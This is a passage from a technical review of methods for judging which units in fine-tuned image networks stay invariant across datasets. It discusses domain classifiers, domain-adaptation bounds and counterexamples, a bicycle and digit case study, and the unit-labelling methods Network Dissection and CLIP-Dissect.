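To compute domain discriminability, Ma and colleagues divide credit for the domain classifier's performance among units according to their weights. This theory doesn't cover that step, because the A-distance depends on the classifier's error, which is measured for the whole layer. The bound also assumes that h learned from source labels only. In fine-tuning, the network also trains on target labels, so it can correct for domain differences that would have made an unchanged source classifier inaccurate.

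### Low weights without invariance

Suppose the domain classifier gives a wheel unit a weight of 1 and a carpet unit a weight of 0.4. Now suppose the layer has ten identical wheel units instead of one. Ten weights of 0.1 produce the same output as a single weight of 1, but their squares add up to 0.1 rather than 1, so regularisation favours the even split. With plenty of pictures and mild regularisation, the total stays at about 1 and each wheel unit gets a weight of about 0.1. All ten then rank below the carpet unit by weight, although any one of them would identify the dataset better on its own than the carpet unit would.

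The order doesn't always change. In the four-picture example, where the datasets separate perfectly, ten copies of the wheel unit would get weights of −0.098 each, while the carpet unit's weight would fall from 0.4 to 0.049. Even then, the weights wouldn't be comparable with those from another layer or network, which might have fewer duplicates. Real duplicates are rarely exact, and small differences between them can make the split of weight among them uneven and unstable across folds.

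The SVM's weights also depend on the scale of each unit's attributions. If the wheel unit's attributions in the four-picture example were a hundred times smaller, 0.03 on catalogue pictures and 0.01 on webcam pictures, they would still separate the datasets perfectly. But the wheel unit would need a very large weight to have any influence, and regularisation discourages large weights, so the SVM would give it −0.04 and the carpet unit 2.0. The usual remedy is to subtract each column's average and divide by its standard deviation before training, but the algorithm of Ma and colleagues doesn't do this. However, rescaling also magnifies the random fluctuations of units that hardly contribute.

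A unit that never activates gets a weight of zero. So does a unit that activates strongly but has no effect on the class score, because its conductance is zero on every picture. For example, the wheel detector that averaged 5.2 on catalogue pictures and 1.7 on webcam pictures would look perfectly invariant if the final layer relied on a spoke detector instead. Ma and colleagues avoid most such cases by including only important units. However, they judge importance on target images, so they may exclude a unit that matters for catalogue bicycles but not for webcam bicycles, which is the kind of unit a test for domain differences should find.

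### High weights without a difference

Large weights can mislead too, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They studied brain recordings, but the argument applies to any linear classifier. Suppose one channel measures a signal plus a disturbance, s + d, and another measures only the disturbance, d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers s exactly, so the best classifier gives them weights of 1 and −1, even though the second channel contains no signal.

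In an image network, d might be the brightness of the picture. A unit that responds only to brightness, and equally on both datasets, would get a large weight if it helped remove the effect of brightness from a wheel unit. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel had almost no correlation with the class (0.04) and the other had a correlation of 0.83. The best classifier gave the first channel twice the weight of the second and reached 0.92. They add that the sign of a weight doesn't show the direction of a channel's relation to the class either.

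They fix this by computing the covariance between each channel and the classifier's output. In the first example, the covariance is zero for the channel that contains only d. This also handles duplicates, because ten identical units each get the full covariance with the output rather than a tenth of it. Covariance still depends on a unit's scale, so correlation is better for ranking units.

### One unit at a time, one class at a time

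A more direct check tests each unit separately. It finds the threshold that best separates the unit's responses on the two datasets, then measures how often that threshold correctly predicts which dataset a held-out image came from. Duplicates, silent units and differences of scale don't cause problems. The ten wheel units would all get the same high accuracy, a silent unit would get 50%, and multiplying a unit's responses by 100 would change nothing. The interface by Ma and colleagues includes a histogram of each unit's attributions on both datasets, so users can do an informal version of this test by eye.

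Testing each unit separately can produce false alarms. If none of 256 units differed between the datasets, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 13 of them. Single-unit tests also miss differences in how units combine. Suppose a wheel unit and a frame unit each fire on half the pictures in both datasets, always together in the catalogue and never together in the webcam pictures. Each unit looks invariant, but the pair identifies the dataset every time. A linear SVM would also miss this difference.

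*DomainDrop* (Guo, Qi and Shi, 2023) uses both approaches in networks trained on several datasets at once. For the single-unit measure, it averages a channel's activation over each dataset, then takes the standard deviation of the averages. This can overlook a channel whose activation is always 4 on one dataset and alternates between 0 and 8 on another, since both averages are 4. The other score multiplies a channel's average activation on an image by its weight in a domain classifier, but duplicate channels would still divide the score between them.

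Guo and colleagues trained a domain classifier at each layer of the network on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. All the classifiers did fairly well, so the datasets differed at every layer, not just in the early layers that respond to edges and colours. The method then switches off high-scoring channels at random during training, which improved accuracy on new datasets. This suggests that the scores are informative overall, but it doesn't validate the score of any particular channel.

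The result of any test depends on which images we include. The wheel detector averaged 5.2 and 1.7 on the two datasets only because wheels were more common in the catalogue, and a difference in the share of bicycles would have the same effect. Ma and colleagues remove this effect in their case studies by ranking units within one class, though this makes the sample smaller. If we compare only images of bicycles, a unit that responds equally to every bicycle looks the same in both datasets. Any remaining difference comes from how the datasets show bicycles, such as the angle or the background.

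### Features that match while the answers are wrong

Even a perfect test of invariance would not show whether an invariant unit means the same thing in both datasets. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a numerical example in which each input is a single number x. In the source dataset, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 if x is above −½ and 0 otherwise. In the target dataset, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 if x is below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. A single rule that answers 1 if x lies between −½ and 3/2, and 0 otherwise, labels every input in both datasets correctly.

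Suppose the network computes a feature z by adding 1 to source inputs and subtracting 1 from target inputs. This doesn't require a dataset label, because source inputs are negative and target inputs are positive.

| Dataset | x | Feature z | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Source | −0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Target | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Target | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

In both datasets z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no classifier can use z to tell them apart and the A-distance is 0. But the label is 1 when z is above ½ in the source dataset and when z is below ½ in the target dataset. Any label a classifier predicts from z is therefore right in one dataset and wrong in the other. Its two error rates add up to 1, so a classifier that makes no mistakes on the source gets every target prediction wrong.

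This doesn't contradict the bound, because λ has changed. Before the transformation, a single rule was right everywhere and λ was 0. Afterwards λ is 1, so the bound allows a target error of 0 + 0 + 1. Nobody can measure λ without target labels. Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces λ with the difference between the correct labelling rules of the two datasets. So matching the distributions and keeping the source error low are enough only if the labelling rules also nearly agree.

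A network fine-tuned on target labels can learn to output 1 when the feature is below ½ and classify the target dataset without error. The feature is then invariant and useful, and the network relies on it, but its effect on the output has reversed, which domain discriminability does not measure.

### When the label proportions differ

Zhao and colleagues also prove a result that does depend on how common each label is. Suppose 90% of the source pictures and 10% of the target pictures show bicycles, and the features match perfectly. A classifier using those features must then answer "bicycle" equally often in both datasets. If it does so half the time, it is wrong on at least 40% of the pictures in each. Answering "bicycle" more or less often can reduce the minimum error on one dataset but increases it on the other, and the two error rates always add up to at least 80%.

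Their general formula covers imperfect matches too:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²

Here d_JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The formula applies when the label distributions differ by at least as much as the feature distributions. In the bicycle example, the label distance is 0.73 and the feature distance is 0, so the formula gives a lower bound of 0.27, which is correct but far below the true minimum of 0.8. In the one-dimensional counterexample, both labels are equally common in both datasets and the formula gives 0, although the errors add up to 1. Equal label proportions therefore remove this obstacle, but invariant features can still lead to large errors.

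Zhao and colleagues looked for the effect in three digit datasets, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which contain the digits in different proportions. They trained networks to classify the source digits while making the datasets indistinguishable. In four pairings, accuracy on the target digits rose quickly for fewer than ten rounds, then slowly declined while accuracy on the source training digits kept improving. The decline fits the theory but doesn't prove that label proportions caused it.

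### Replies to the counterexample

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) accepts the result and calls methods that seek invariant features "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. It proposes matching the features within each class instead, so that source bicycles have similar features to target bicycles, whatever their share of the pictures. This would expose the counterexample immediately, because among inputs labelled 1, z lies between ½ and 1 in the source dataset and between 0 and ½ in the target dataset. This is also a good reason to compare units within one class, as Ma and colleagues do. Adaptation methods have to estimate the target classes, but anyone who fine-tunes a network already has labels for both datasets.

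The theory behind this reply assumes that the datasets have the same classes. *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift* (2026) extends it to cases where one dataset has classes that the other lacks. Comparing units within one class also requires shared classes, which is a problem when a network moves from ImageNet's objects to the scenes in Places.

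Matching within classes can also be enforced too strongly. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an experiment on PACS that varied how strongly training enforced invariance, from 0 to 10. At 10, a classifier predicting the dataset from pictures of the same class did little better than chance, and accuracy on the target dataset collapsed. Accuracy was highest at 0.01, which left much of the dataset information intact. Accuracy may have collapsed at 10 for the same reason that random mixing failed in the word-labelling experiment, which is that information about the classes disappeared along with information about the dataset.

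A network can also do well on a new dataset without invariant features. Shen, Jones and colleagues (*Connect, Not Collapse*, 2022) studied contrastive pre-training, which teaches a network without labels to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. They pre-trained networks on pictures from both the source and target datasets, then fine-tuned them with source labels only. The results on the target dataset were competitive with those of methods that enforce invariance, but the features still differed considerably between datasets. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (*Beyond Separability*, 2022) prove that this can happen when pictures of the same class in different datasets, such as photographed and cartoon dogs, are more closely related than pictures of different classes in different datasets.

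Suppose a layer has two units. The first outputs 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and the second outputs 0 for photographs and 5 for cartoons. A classifier trained on photographs that uses only the first unit classifies every cartoon correctly, even though the second unit's output fully identifies the dataset. The divergence is at its maximum of 2, so the bound allows a target error of 1 when the actual error is 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that features that make the datasets easy to distinguish leave the bound loose, and that a loose bound permits a high error without implying one. Domain discriminability would correctly distinguish the two units, scoring the first 0 and the second 0.4. The scores would be the same if the first unit output −1 for cartoon dogs and 1 for cartoon cats, although the classifier would then get every cartoon wrong.

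## A case study of bicycles and handwritten digits

Ma and colleagues tested their methods on two fine-tuned networks. One was trained on product photographs and then fine-tuned on webcam photographs of the same kinds of object, and the other was trained on house numbers and then fine-tuned on handwritten digits.

### Product photographs and webcam photographs

For the first experiment, Ma and colleagues trained AlexNet on the 2,817 Amazon pictures in Office-31, then fine-tuned it on the 795 webcam pictures, which have the same 31 labels. Before fine-tuning, the network correctly classified about 80% of the Amazon pictures held out for validation, but only about 40% of the webcam pictures.

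The two sets of pictures differ in several ways. Saenko, Kulis and colleagues (2010) explain in *Adapting Visual Category Models to New Domains* that the Amazon pictures have studio lighting and typically show an object from one standard viewpoint. The webcam pictures are 640 by 480 pixels and very noisy, with distorted colours. Older classifiers performed far worse than AlexNet after the change. When Saenko and colleagues gave each picture the label of the most similar Amazon training picture, the label was right for 33% of other Amazon pictures but only 3% of webcam pictures, which is no better than guessing among 31 classes. AlexNet's 40% suggests that some of its detectors were useful on webcam pictures before fine-tuning.

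Ma and colleagues don't say whether they first trained AlexNet on ImageNet, so it is unclear where those detectors came from. An accuracy of 80% would be surprisingly high for such a large network if it were trained on only about 90 pictures per class. If they did start from ImageNet, some detectors in the source network may predate the training on Amazon pictures, because ImageNet has classes for mountain bikes and filing cabinets.

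Within the bicycle class, Ma and colleagues sorted the important units by domain discriminability, which measures how much a unit helps predict which dataset a picture came from. To judge what each unit detects, they looked at images generated by adjusting pixels until the unit responded strongly. The three units that best told the datasets apart responded to flat ellipses. These were probably tyres, since product photographs show bicycles from the side, where wheels look circular, while webcam photographs also show them from other angles, where wheels look elliptical. The invariant units included those for handlebars and frames, such as neuron 173 in layer 5.

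Viewpoint plausibly explains the tyres but not the frames. A bicycle's frame lies in the same plane as its wheels, so turning the bicycle narrows both in the image by about the same factor. The frame units may respond to a small detail that looks similar from many angles, such as two tubes meeting at a joint.

The result also doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the tyre units, since an unchanged ellipse detector would still score high if ellipses were more common in one set of pictures.

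The source and target networks classified bicycles equally well despite the difference in the tyre units, so discriminability did not predict accuracy for this class. Perhaps the handlebar and frame units were enough to recognise a bicycle, or perhaps the tyre units contributed less on one of the datasets but still enough to matter. Switching off the tyre units would help decide between these explanations, because accuracy should hardly change if the other units are sufficient.

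For file cabinets, by contrast, connections changed even between early layers, where units mostly detect edges and colours. The target network applies the same weights to every picture, so this result doesn't show that fine-tuning rewrote the early layers for file cabinets in particular. Classes differ in which connections are active enough to count as important and which units contribute to the class score. A class that the source network handles badly on webcam pictures can therefore seem to have lost its old connections even if the filters at both ends have barely changed.

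Colour may also have played a part. In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet network on photographs of celebrities. Units in the lower layers mostly changed which colours they responded to, while still responding to the same patterns. If the webcam's distorted colours caused a similar shift, different early connections could become the most active without any edge detector disappearing.

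### House numbers and handwritten digits

In the second experiment, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a network from SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs, to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For the class "8", the most invariant units were circle detectors. This makes sense because an 8 has two loops in both datasets, although the colours and backgrounds differ.

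The comparison covers only pictures of 8s, so it can't show whether the circle units help the network distinguish an 8 from a 0, 6 or 9, which also contain loops. The units' invariance also doesn't establish that they came from the house-number network, because a network trained only on handwritten digits would probably learn to detect loops too.

The pairing of target neuron 245 with source neuron 54 may reflect near-duplicate units rather than a real change of role. Neuron 37 rose from rank 16 to rank 5 in importance, but a unit can move up without detecting anything new, because later layers may give its output more weight. It can also rise without contributing more than before, if the eleven units it overtakes contribute less. Ranks alone don't distinguish these cases, but the conductances Ma and colleagues used to compute them could.

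### Judging units from generated images

Words such as "tyre" and "handlebar" are interpretations of generated images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much people learn from such images. Participants saw images that strongly activate a unit, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it. They were correct 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. When they saw only one image, the figures fell to 65% and 73%.

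So generated images are informative, but the test was much easier than naming a unit's role. Borowski and colleagues chose one photograph that gave the unit a very high activation and one that gave it a very low activation. Someone could pick a photograph of a bicycle over one of a lawn without knowing whether the unit detects tyres, plates or the brims of hats. Researchers tend to publish the units that look clearest, but this seems less worrying after the experiment, because participants did only slightly better on hand-picked units than on random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

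Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic problem in *Don't trust your eyes*. They built networks whose generated images show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks respond to photographs. They also found that ordinary networks process generated images very differently from natural ones. The ellipses therefore show what can strongly activate three units, but something else may activate them in a photograph of a bicycle. A direct test of the interpretation would be to paint out the tyres in the webcam pictures and check whether those units' activations fall.

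We can also detect a change in a unit without naming what it responds to. *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, which also relies on generated images, warns that people tend to make up stories when images are ambiguous, and recommends following up with measurements. *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks* (2020) uses one such measurement on networks fine-tuned on art. It counts how many of the 100 pictures that activate a channel most before fine-tuning are still in the top 100 afterwards. If 90 of the tyre unit's top 100 pictures stayed the same, it probably still responds to much the same things. If only 5 did, the unit would need a new label even if the two generated images looked alike.

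### Few pictures and no ablation

The webcam validation set has only about four pictures per class. A network that classifies 70% of webcam bicycles correctly would get all four right about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and one that classifies 95% correctly would do so about 81% of the time. Networks with quite different accuracies can therefore get the same score on four pictures. The finding that both networks classified bicycles equally well is a reason to doubt that discriminability predicts accuracy, but it isn't strong evidence that the tyre units made no difference.

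The four pictures may not be independent of the training pictures either. According to Saenko and colleagues, the webcam set contains five objects per class, which works out at about five photographs of each object. Unless Ma and colleagues kept all the photographs of an object on the same side of the split, the target network could have trained on the same bicycles it was tested on. This would raise the target network's score but not the source network's, because the source network trained on Amazon pictures.

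The ranking of units is also based on few pictures. The method keeps the top 10% of layer 5's 256 units, or about 26. Even with every bicycle picture in both datasets, the domain classifier would have to estimate those 26 weights from roughly 91 Amazon and 26 webcam pictures. Near-duplicate units would make this harder. When Szabó and colleagues fine-tuned on small datasets, one with 80 pictures per class and another with 200, many higher-level channels came to look so similar that they were often impossible to tell apart. The three ellipse units could be near-copies of one another, in which case they amount to one finding about ellipses rather than three.

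One could check the result with a simpler ranking. *IDANI* (2022), which adapts language models to new kinds of text, ranks neurons either by the absolute weights of a domain classifier or by the absolute difference between a neuron's average activations on the two datasets. It notes that the second method did better in an earlier study where researchers altered neurons to change grammatical information, though this may not hold for images. If the ellipse units also ranked highest by average attributions, duplicates and regularisation would be very unlikely to explain their rank.

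The most serious gap is that Ma and colleagues did not ablate any units. Even if a unit adds a lot to the bicycle score, removing it changes the answer only if another class then scores higher. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses a more direct test, switching off individual neurons and measuring how far accuracy drops for each class. Doing this to neuron 173 on webcam pictures would show whether the target network needs it to recognise bicycles, and whether accuracy drops more for bicycles than for other classes.

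*AngioDG* (2025), a method for tracing blood vessels in X-ray images, defines invariance by ablation. It removes each channel in the first convolutional layer and calls the channel "domain-invariant" if performance gets worse, or domain-specific if performance improves. By this definition, a tyre unit would count as invariant as long as it helped the network recognise bicycles, even if its responses identified the dataset perfectly. *AngioDG* classifies the channels using only pictures from the source dataset, and describes this as a heuristic.

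Ma and colleagues also interviewed two experts. Interviews can help show whether analysts find the interface useful, but they can't confirm that a unit detects tyres or that the network relies on it.

### Later work

Neither experiment appears to have a published replication. The nearest independent evidence comes from the study by Szabó and colleagues, published the same year. Besides the colour changes in lower layers, they saw middle-layer detectors for parts of animal faces become detectors for parts of human faces, often with only subtle adjustments. This supports the general idea that fine-tuning can reuse part detectors, but it also relies on generated images and does not address whether tyres or handlebars are more invariant.

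Xiao, Ding and Liu (2023), in *Visualizing Transferred Knowledge*, instead look for shared parts by learning prototypes from a network that has adapted to a new dataset without using its labels. Each prototype corresponds to a patch of a source picture. They then use a second classifier to reproduce the network's answers from how closely a picture's patches resemble the prototypes. On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four visual styles, this classifier was right on 62.99% of target pictures, against 63.20% for the original network. On a larger collection the gap was wider, at 54.00% against 58.24%. The similar accuracy on Office-Home is some evidence that the matching patches capture information the network uses. The tyre and handlebar interpretations have no such check. But a prototype combines all the channels at a position, so the method doesn't identify individual units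 that carried over.

Guo and colleagues randomly switched off channels that reveal which dataset a picture came from during training. On PACS, average accuracy on the dataset left out of training rose from 81.00% to 85.06%. Nearly all of the gain came from drawn and painted pictures, with sketches rising from 71.67% to 83.15% and photographs only from 95.38% to 95.45%. However, PLACE, a method in their comparison that drops channels at random without targeting the dataset-revealing ones, reached 84.51%, so much of the improvement may come from dropping channels, regardless of which ones. The experiment also kept the target pictures out of training, whereas Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled webcam pictures, so their network could learn to use tyre units that respond differently to the two datasets.

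## Labelling what units detect before and after fine-tuning

People named the tyre and handlebar units in the bicycle study by looking at generated images, which is slow and hard to do consistently for a whole layer. Automatic methods apply the same rule to every unit before and after fine-tuning, so researchers can count how many names stay the same. Network Dissection compares a unit's activation maps with pictures in which people have marked where things are. CLIP-Dissect uses a second network to find a word for the pictures that activate a unit most. Both produce a concept label, which describes what a unit responds to but not how its response affects the network's output.

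### Network Dissection

Zhou and colleagues use Broden, a collection of pictures labelled with 1,197 concepts. Each concept is a colour, texture, material, part, object or scene. Most labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept, though texture and scene labels apply to a whole picture. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

The procedure for one unit is as follows:

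1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all pictures, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels where the activation reaches the threshold.
4. For each concept, measure how well the marked pixels overlap with the pixels that people labelled.
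5. Give the unit the concept with the highest overlap, and count the unit as a detector if the overlap exceeds 0.04.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σₓ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σₓ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

M(x) is the set of marked pixels in picture x, and L(x) is the set of pixels labelled with the concept. The numerator counts pixels in both sets, and the denominator counts pixels in at least one. The sums include only pictures with some label from the concept's category, so a picture without any part labels doesn't lower a wheel detector's score.

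Suppose the method marks 5,000 pixels across all the pictures for some unit. Wheels cover 8,000 pixels, of which 2,000 are marked. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 2,000 = 11,000 pixels, so the IoU for "wheel" is 2,000/11,000, or 0.18. If no other concept scores higher, the method labels the unit a wheel detector.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds such scores unimpressive. Even the best published examples reach only about 0.3, and the cut-off of 0.04 is unexplained. The scores are low partly because so few pixels are marked. If wheels covered 100,000 of the million pixels, a unit with all 5,000 marked pixels on wheels would still score only 0.05. A unit that responded at random would score at most about 0.005 for any concept, so 0.04 is at least eight times the chance level.

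For smaller concepts, though, the cut-off is lenient. If wheels cover 8,000 pixels, a unit reaches 0.04 when just 500 of its 5,000 marked pixels are on wheels (500/12,500). The other 90% of its strongest activations could be on anything. Zhou and colleagues reply that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. That helps with comparing networks, but it doesn't make any particular unit's label more reliable.

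The 0.5% threshold also affects which label a unit gets. Zhou and colleagues show one unit that responds most strongly to paintings and another that responds most strongly to horses. With a looser threshold, both get the label "brown". A unit's label therefore describes only its strongest responses, and fine-tuning could change the label while leaving most of the unit's responses unchanged.

People agree with Network Dissection's labels more often for units in deep layers than in early ones. Raters saw the image patches that most strongly activated an AlexNet unit and voted on whether its label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, 71% of the votes on Network Dissection's labels were positive, compared with 91% for descriptions people wrote. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

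### How many AlexNet units kept their label

When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet from ImageNet to Places, 139 of the units in its last convolutional layer (54%) still detected the same concept. After fine-tuning from Places to ImageNet, 135 (53%) did.

Of the 117 units that came to detect a different concept during fine-tuning on Places, 47 switched to one with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colours and 13 to a similar type of object. The other 8 showed no clear similarity between the old and new concepts. The unit that changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls was labelled "white" and "crystalline" in between. Two other dog detectors became detectors for horses and cows, which appear in Places scenes such as pastures and corrals. In the network trained on Places and fine-tuned on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors,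 including one that had detected hair.

These examples suggest that fine-tuning often adjusts an existing detector instead of building a new one. The count of 109 related changes out of 117 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues don't report how often two unrelated concepts would seem similar. Two concepts can match in shape, texture, colour or type. If each match had an independent 30% chance of occurring by accident, 76% of random pairs would have at least one.

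The 139 units that kept their concept and the 117 that changed add up to all 256 units in the layer, even though some units presumably scored below 0.04 for every concept. Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they treated those units. They may have used the best-scoring concept however low its score, in which case weak and unstable labels would inflate the number of changes. Or they may have counted units without a label before and after fine-tuning as unchanged, which would inflate the number kept.

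The effect could be large. Human raters accepted a description as valid for only 194 of the layer's 256 units. This criterion differs from the 0.04 cut-off, but it gives a rough idea of how many units lack a clear concept. If the other 62 units were all among those that changed, then 139 of the 194 clear units (72%) kept their concept. If they were all among the unchanged units, only 77 (40%) did.

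A unit can also change while keeping its label. Freiesleben notes that up to 37 units in a ResNet, a later and deeper kind of convolutional network, have the label "airplane". Those units are unlikely to be identical, and Zhou and colleagues' examples show that detectors with the same label can respond to things that look quite different. If fine-tuning changed a unit from detecting airplane tails to detecting wings, Network Dissection might label it "airplane" both times. So the true share of unchanged units could be higher or lower than 54%.

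### Labels that change by accident

Some units have two labels with nearly equal scores. If a unit scores 0.060 for "wheel" and 0.059 for "plate", a tiny change in its weights can reverse the order. Counting this as a change of concept would be misleading, since the unit responds almost exactly as before.

To estimate how often this happens, an experimenter could train the source network further on its own dataset, for as many steps as the fine-tuning took, and count the labels that change. Zhou and colleagues report no such control. If this extra training changed 20% of the labels, we would expect about 51 of the 256 units to change label even without a new dataset, which would make the 117 observed changes much less striking.

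The choice of pictures adds another source of error. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat labelling as estimation from a sample: the pictures stand in for all the pictures one might have used. They derive how far a measured score can be from its true value. For IoU computed on whole pictures, where a unit either fires or doesn't, the margin is

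r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n)

Here |C| is the number of concepts, δ is the accepted risk that the margin fails for at least one concept, and n is the number of pictures in which the unit fires or the concept appears. With 1,197 concepts and a risk of 5%, r is 0.073 for n = 1,000, which is larger than the cut-off, and 0.023 for n = 10,000. Actual errors are usually smaller than such worst-case margins, and the formula doesn't apply exactly to Network Dissection, which works with pixels. Still, a few hundred pictures of a concept are too few to rank a concept scoring 0.060 above one scoring 0.059.

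In a fine-tuning study, labelling error partly cancels if both networks are tested on the same pictures. A unit that hasn't changed will get the same label twice, even if that label is wrong. Units that have changed slightly are still a problem, because their labels can depend on a handful of pictures.

As a remedy, Yan and colleagues resample the available pictures many times, label the unit again with each sample, and collect the results into a set that contains the true concept with a chosen probability. Researchers studying fine-tuning could use these sets instead of single labels and count a unit as changed only if its sets before and after fine-tuning have no concept in common. For example, a unit labelled "wheel or plate" before fine-tuning and "plate or wheel" after would count as unchanged.

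### CLIP-Dissect

Network Dissection can only use concepts for which someone has labelled pictures pixel by pixel. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids the need for these labels by using CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the text is the picture's caption, so comparing lists shows how well any word fits any picture.

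CLIP-Dissect takes a set of unlabelled pictures and a vocabulary, typically the 20,000 most common English words. It first computes how well each word fits each picture. It then records the unit's average activation on each picture, and finally picks the word with the highest score:

score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

B is the set of pictures that activate the unit most. The first term is high if the word t fits all of them, and p(t | B) comes from multiplying CLIP's probabilities for the individual pictures. The second term penalises words that fit many other units, because p(t) is the average of the same quantity over all units in the layer. The standard version sets λ to 1 and uses only the top 100 pictures, with slightly less weight on the lower-ranked ones.

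The second term can cause a problem when comparing networks before and after fine-tuning. If a unit has two top pictures and CLIP gives each a probability of 0.4 for "bird" and 0.5 for "animal", then p(t | B) is 0.16 for "bird" and 0.25 for "animal".

| | Layer average, "bird" | Layer average, "animal" | Ratio for "bird" | Ratio for "animal" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 8 | 5 | bird |
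| After fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.10 | 2 | 2.5 | animal |

When λ is 1, the unit's label is the word with the higher ratio of p(t | B) to p(t). In this invented example, the unit has the same top pictures in both networks, and its label changes only because other units have started responding to birds.

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on final-layer units, where the correct label is the name of the unit's class. On a network trained on Places, it found the exact name for 58% of the units whose class is in Broden, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. Its accuracy depended heavily on the pictures it used. On an ImageNet network, with the class names as the vocabulary, it labelled 95% of units correctly with ImageNet pictures, 70.5% with Broden pictures and 46% with pictures from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds.

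Hidden units have no official names, so two evaluators compared the labels of 500 units with the ten pictures that most activated each one. On average, they rated 65.5% of the labels as a good match. In a larger test with paid raters, the labels scored 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for random words. Some mistakes are easy to understand, such as "zebra" for an early unit that seems to detect stripes and "underwater" for another that probably detects blue. If the first label became "stripes" after fine-tuning, the label would have improved, but the unit might not have changed.

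### Bird species and blood cells

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to study fine-tuning in vision transformers. They took three networks with the same design but different pretraining. One was trained on labelled ImageNet images, one (DINOv2) on unlabelled images, and the third was CLIP's own image encoder. They fine-tuned each on photographs of 200 bird species and, separately, on microscope images of 8 types of blood cell.

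The study labelled the 768 outputs of the MLP in each of the 12 layers, not the 3,072 neurons inside it. In each layer, it kept only the labels that scored above that layer's average, which left roughly 310 to 330. It then sorted these labels into categories and compared each category's share of the labelled units before and after fine-tuning.

| Category | Fine-tuned on birds | Fine-tuned on blood cells |
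|---|---|---|
| Colours | grew | grew |
| Textures and materials | about the same | grew |
| Natural elements and organisms | grew slightly | shrank |
| Objects and machines | shrank | shrank |
| Activities | shrank | shrank |

These are averages over the three networks, and Dorszewski and colleagues show the sizes of the changes only in graphs. Before fine-tuning, early layers had fewer than 100 different concepts, because many units shared a label such as "green" (19 units in the first layer of one network). Late layers had about twice as many different concepts, but that number generally fell after fine-tuning.

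On birds, the share of labels for natural elements and organisms rose sharply in CLIP's late layers but hardly changed in the other two networks. DINOv2's labels changed least overall, and it had the highest accuracy, at 87%, compared with 84% for the network trained on labelled ImageNet pictures and 80% for CLIP. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 already had most of the features it needed. Results from three networks are only a hint of this, but they show that a large shift in labels needn't go with better results. On blood cells, DINOv2's labels also shifted a long way towards colours and textures, and all three networks reached 98% or 99% accuracy.

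The share of units in each category doesn't show how many units kept their concept. If 50 colour units became texture units and 50 texture units became colour units, the shares would stay the same even though 100 units had changed. The set of labelled units can also change, because a unit may score above the average in one network and below it in the other. Dorszewski and colleagues found that using a fixed threshold instead did not change their results on fine-tuning.

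Another weakness of the blood-cell result is that the units were labelled using images from ImageNet and Broden and a vocabulary of common English words. If fine-tuning turned a unit into a detector for the dark nucleus of a white blood cell, the unit might respond most to purple dots among everyday photographs, and CLIP-Dissect would probably label it "purple" or "dotted". Part of the increase in colour and texture labels could therefore come from units that had become more specialised. Labelling the same units with blood-cell images would help to show whether they detect general colours and textures or specific features of blood cells.

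Dorszewski and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet50, which reached 76% on birds and 98% on blood cells, but they discuss the shifts only for the transformers. It is therefore unclear whether a convolutional network would show the same pattern on these datasets. The AlexNet counts don't help much, since they concern individual units and different datasets.

### When the vocabulary lacks the right word

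Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Network Dissection misses concepts absent from Broden, such as the corner of a room. A unit that detects something narrower than a Broden concept, like the leg of a wooden stool, gets a low score for "chair" and may not count as a detector at all. This matters more when the second dataset is specialised, because fine-tuning may create detectors for concepts that Broden doesn't label.

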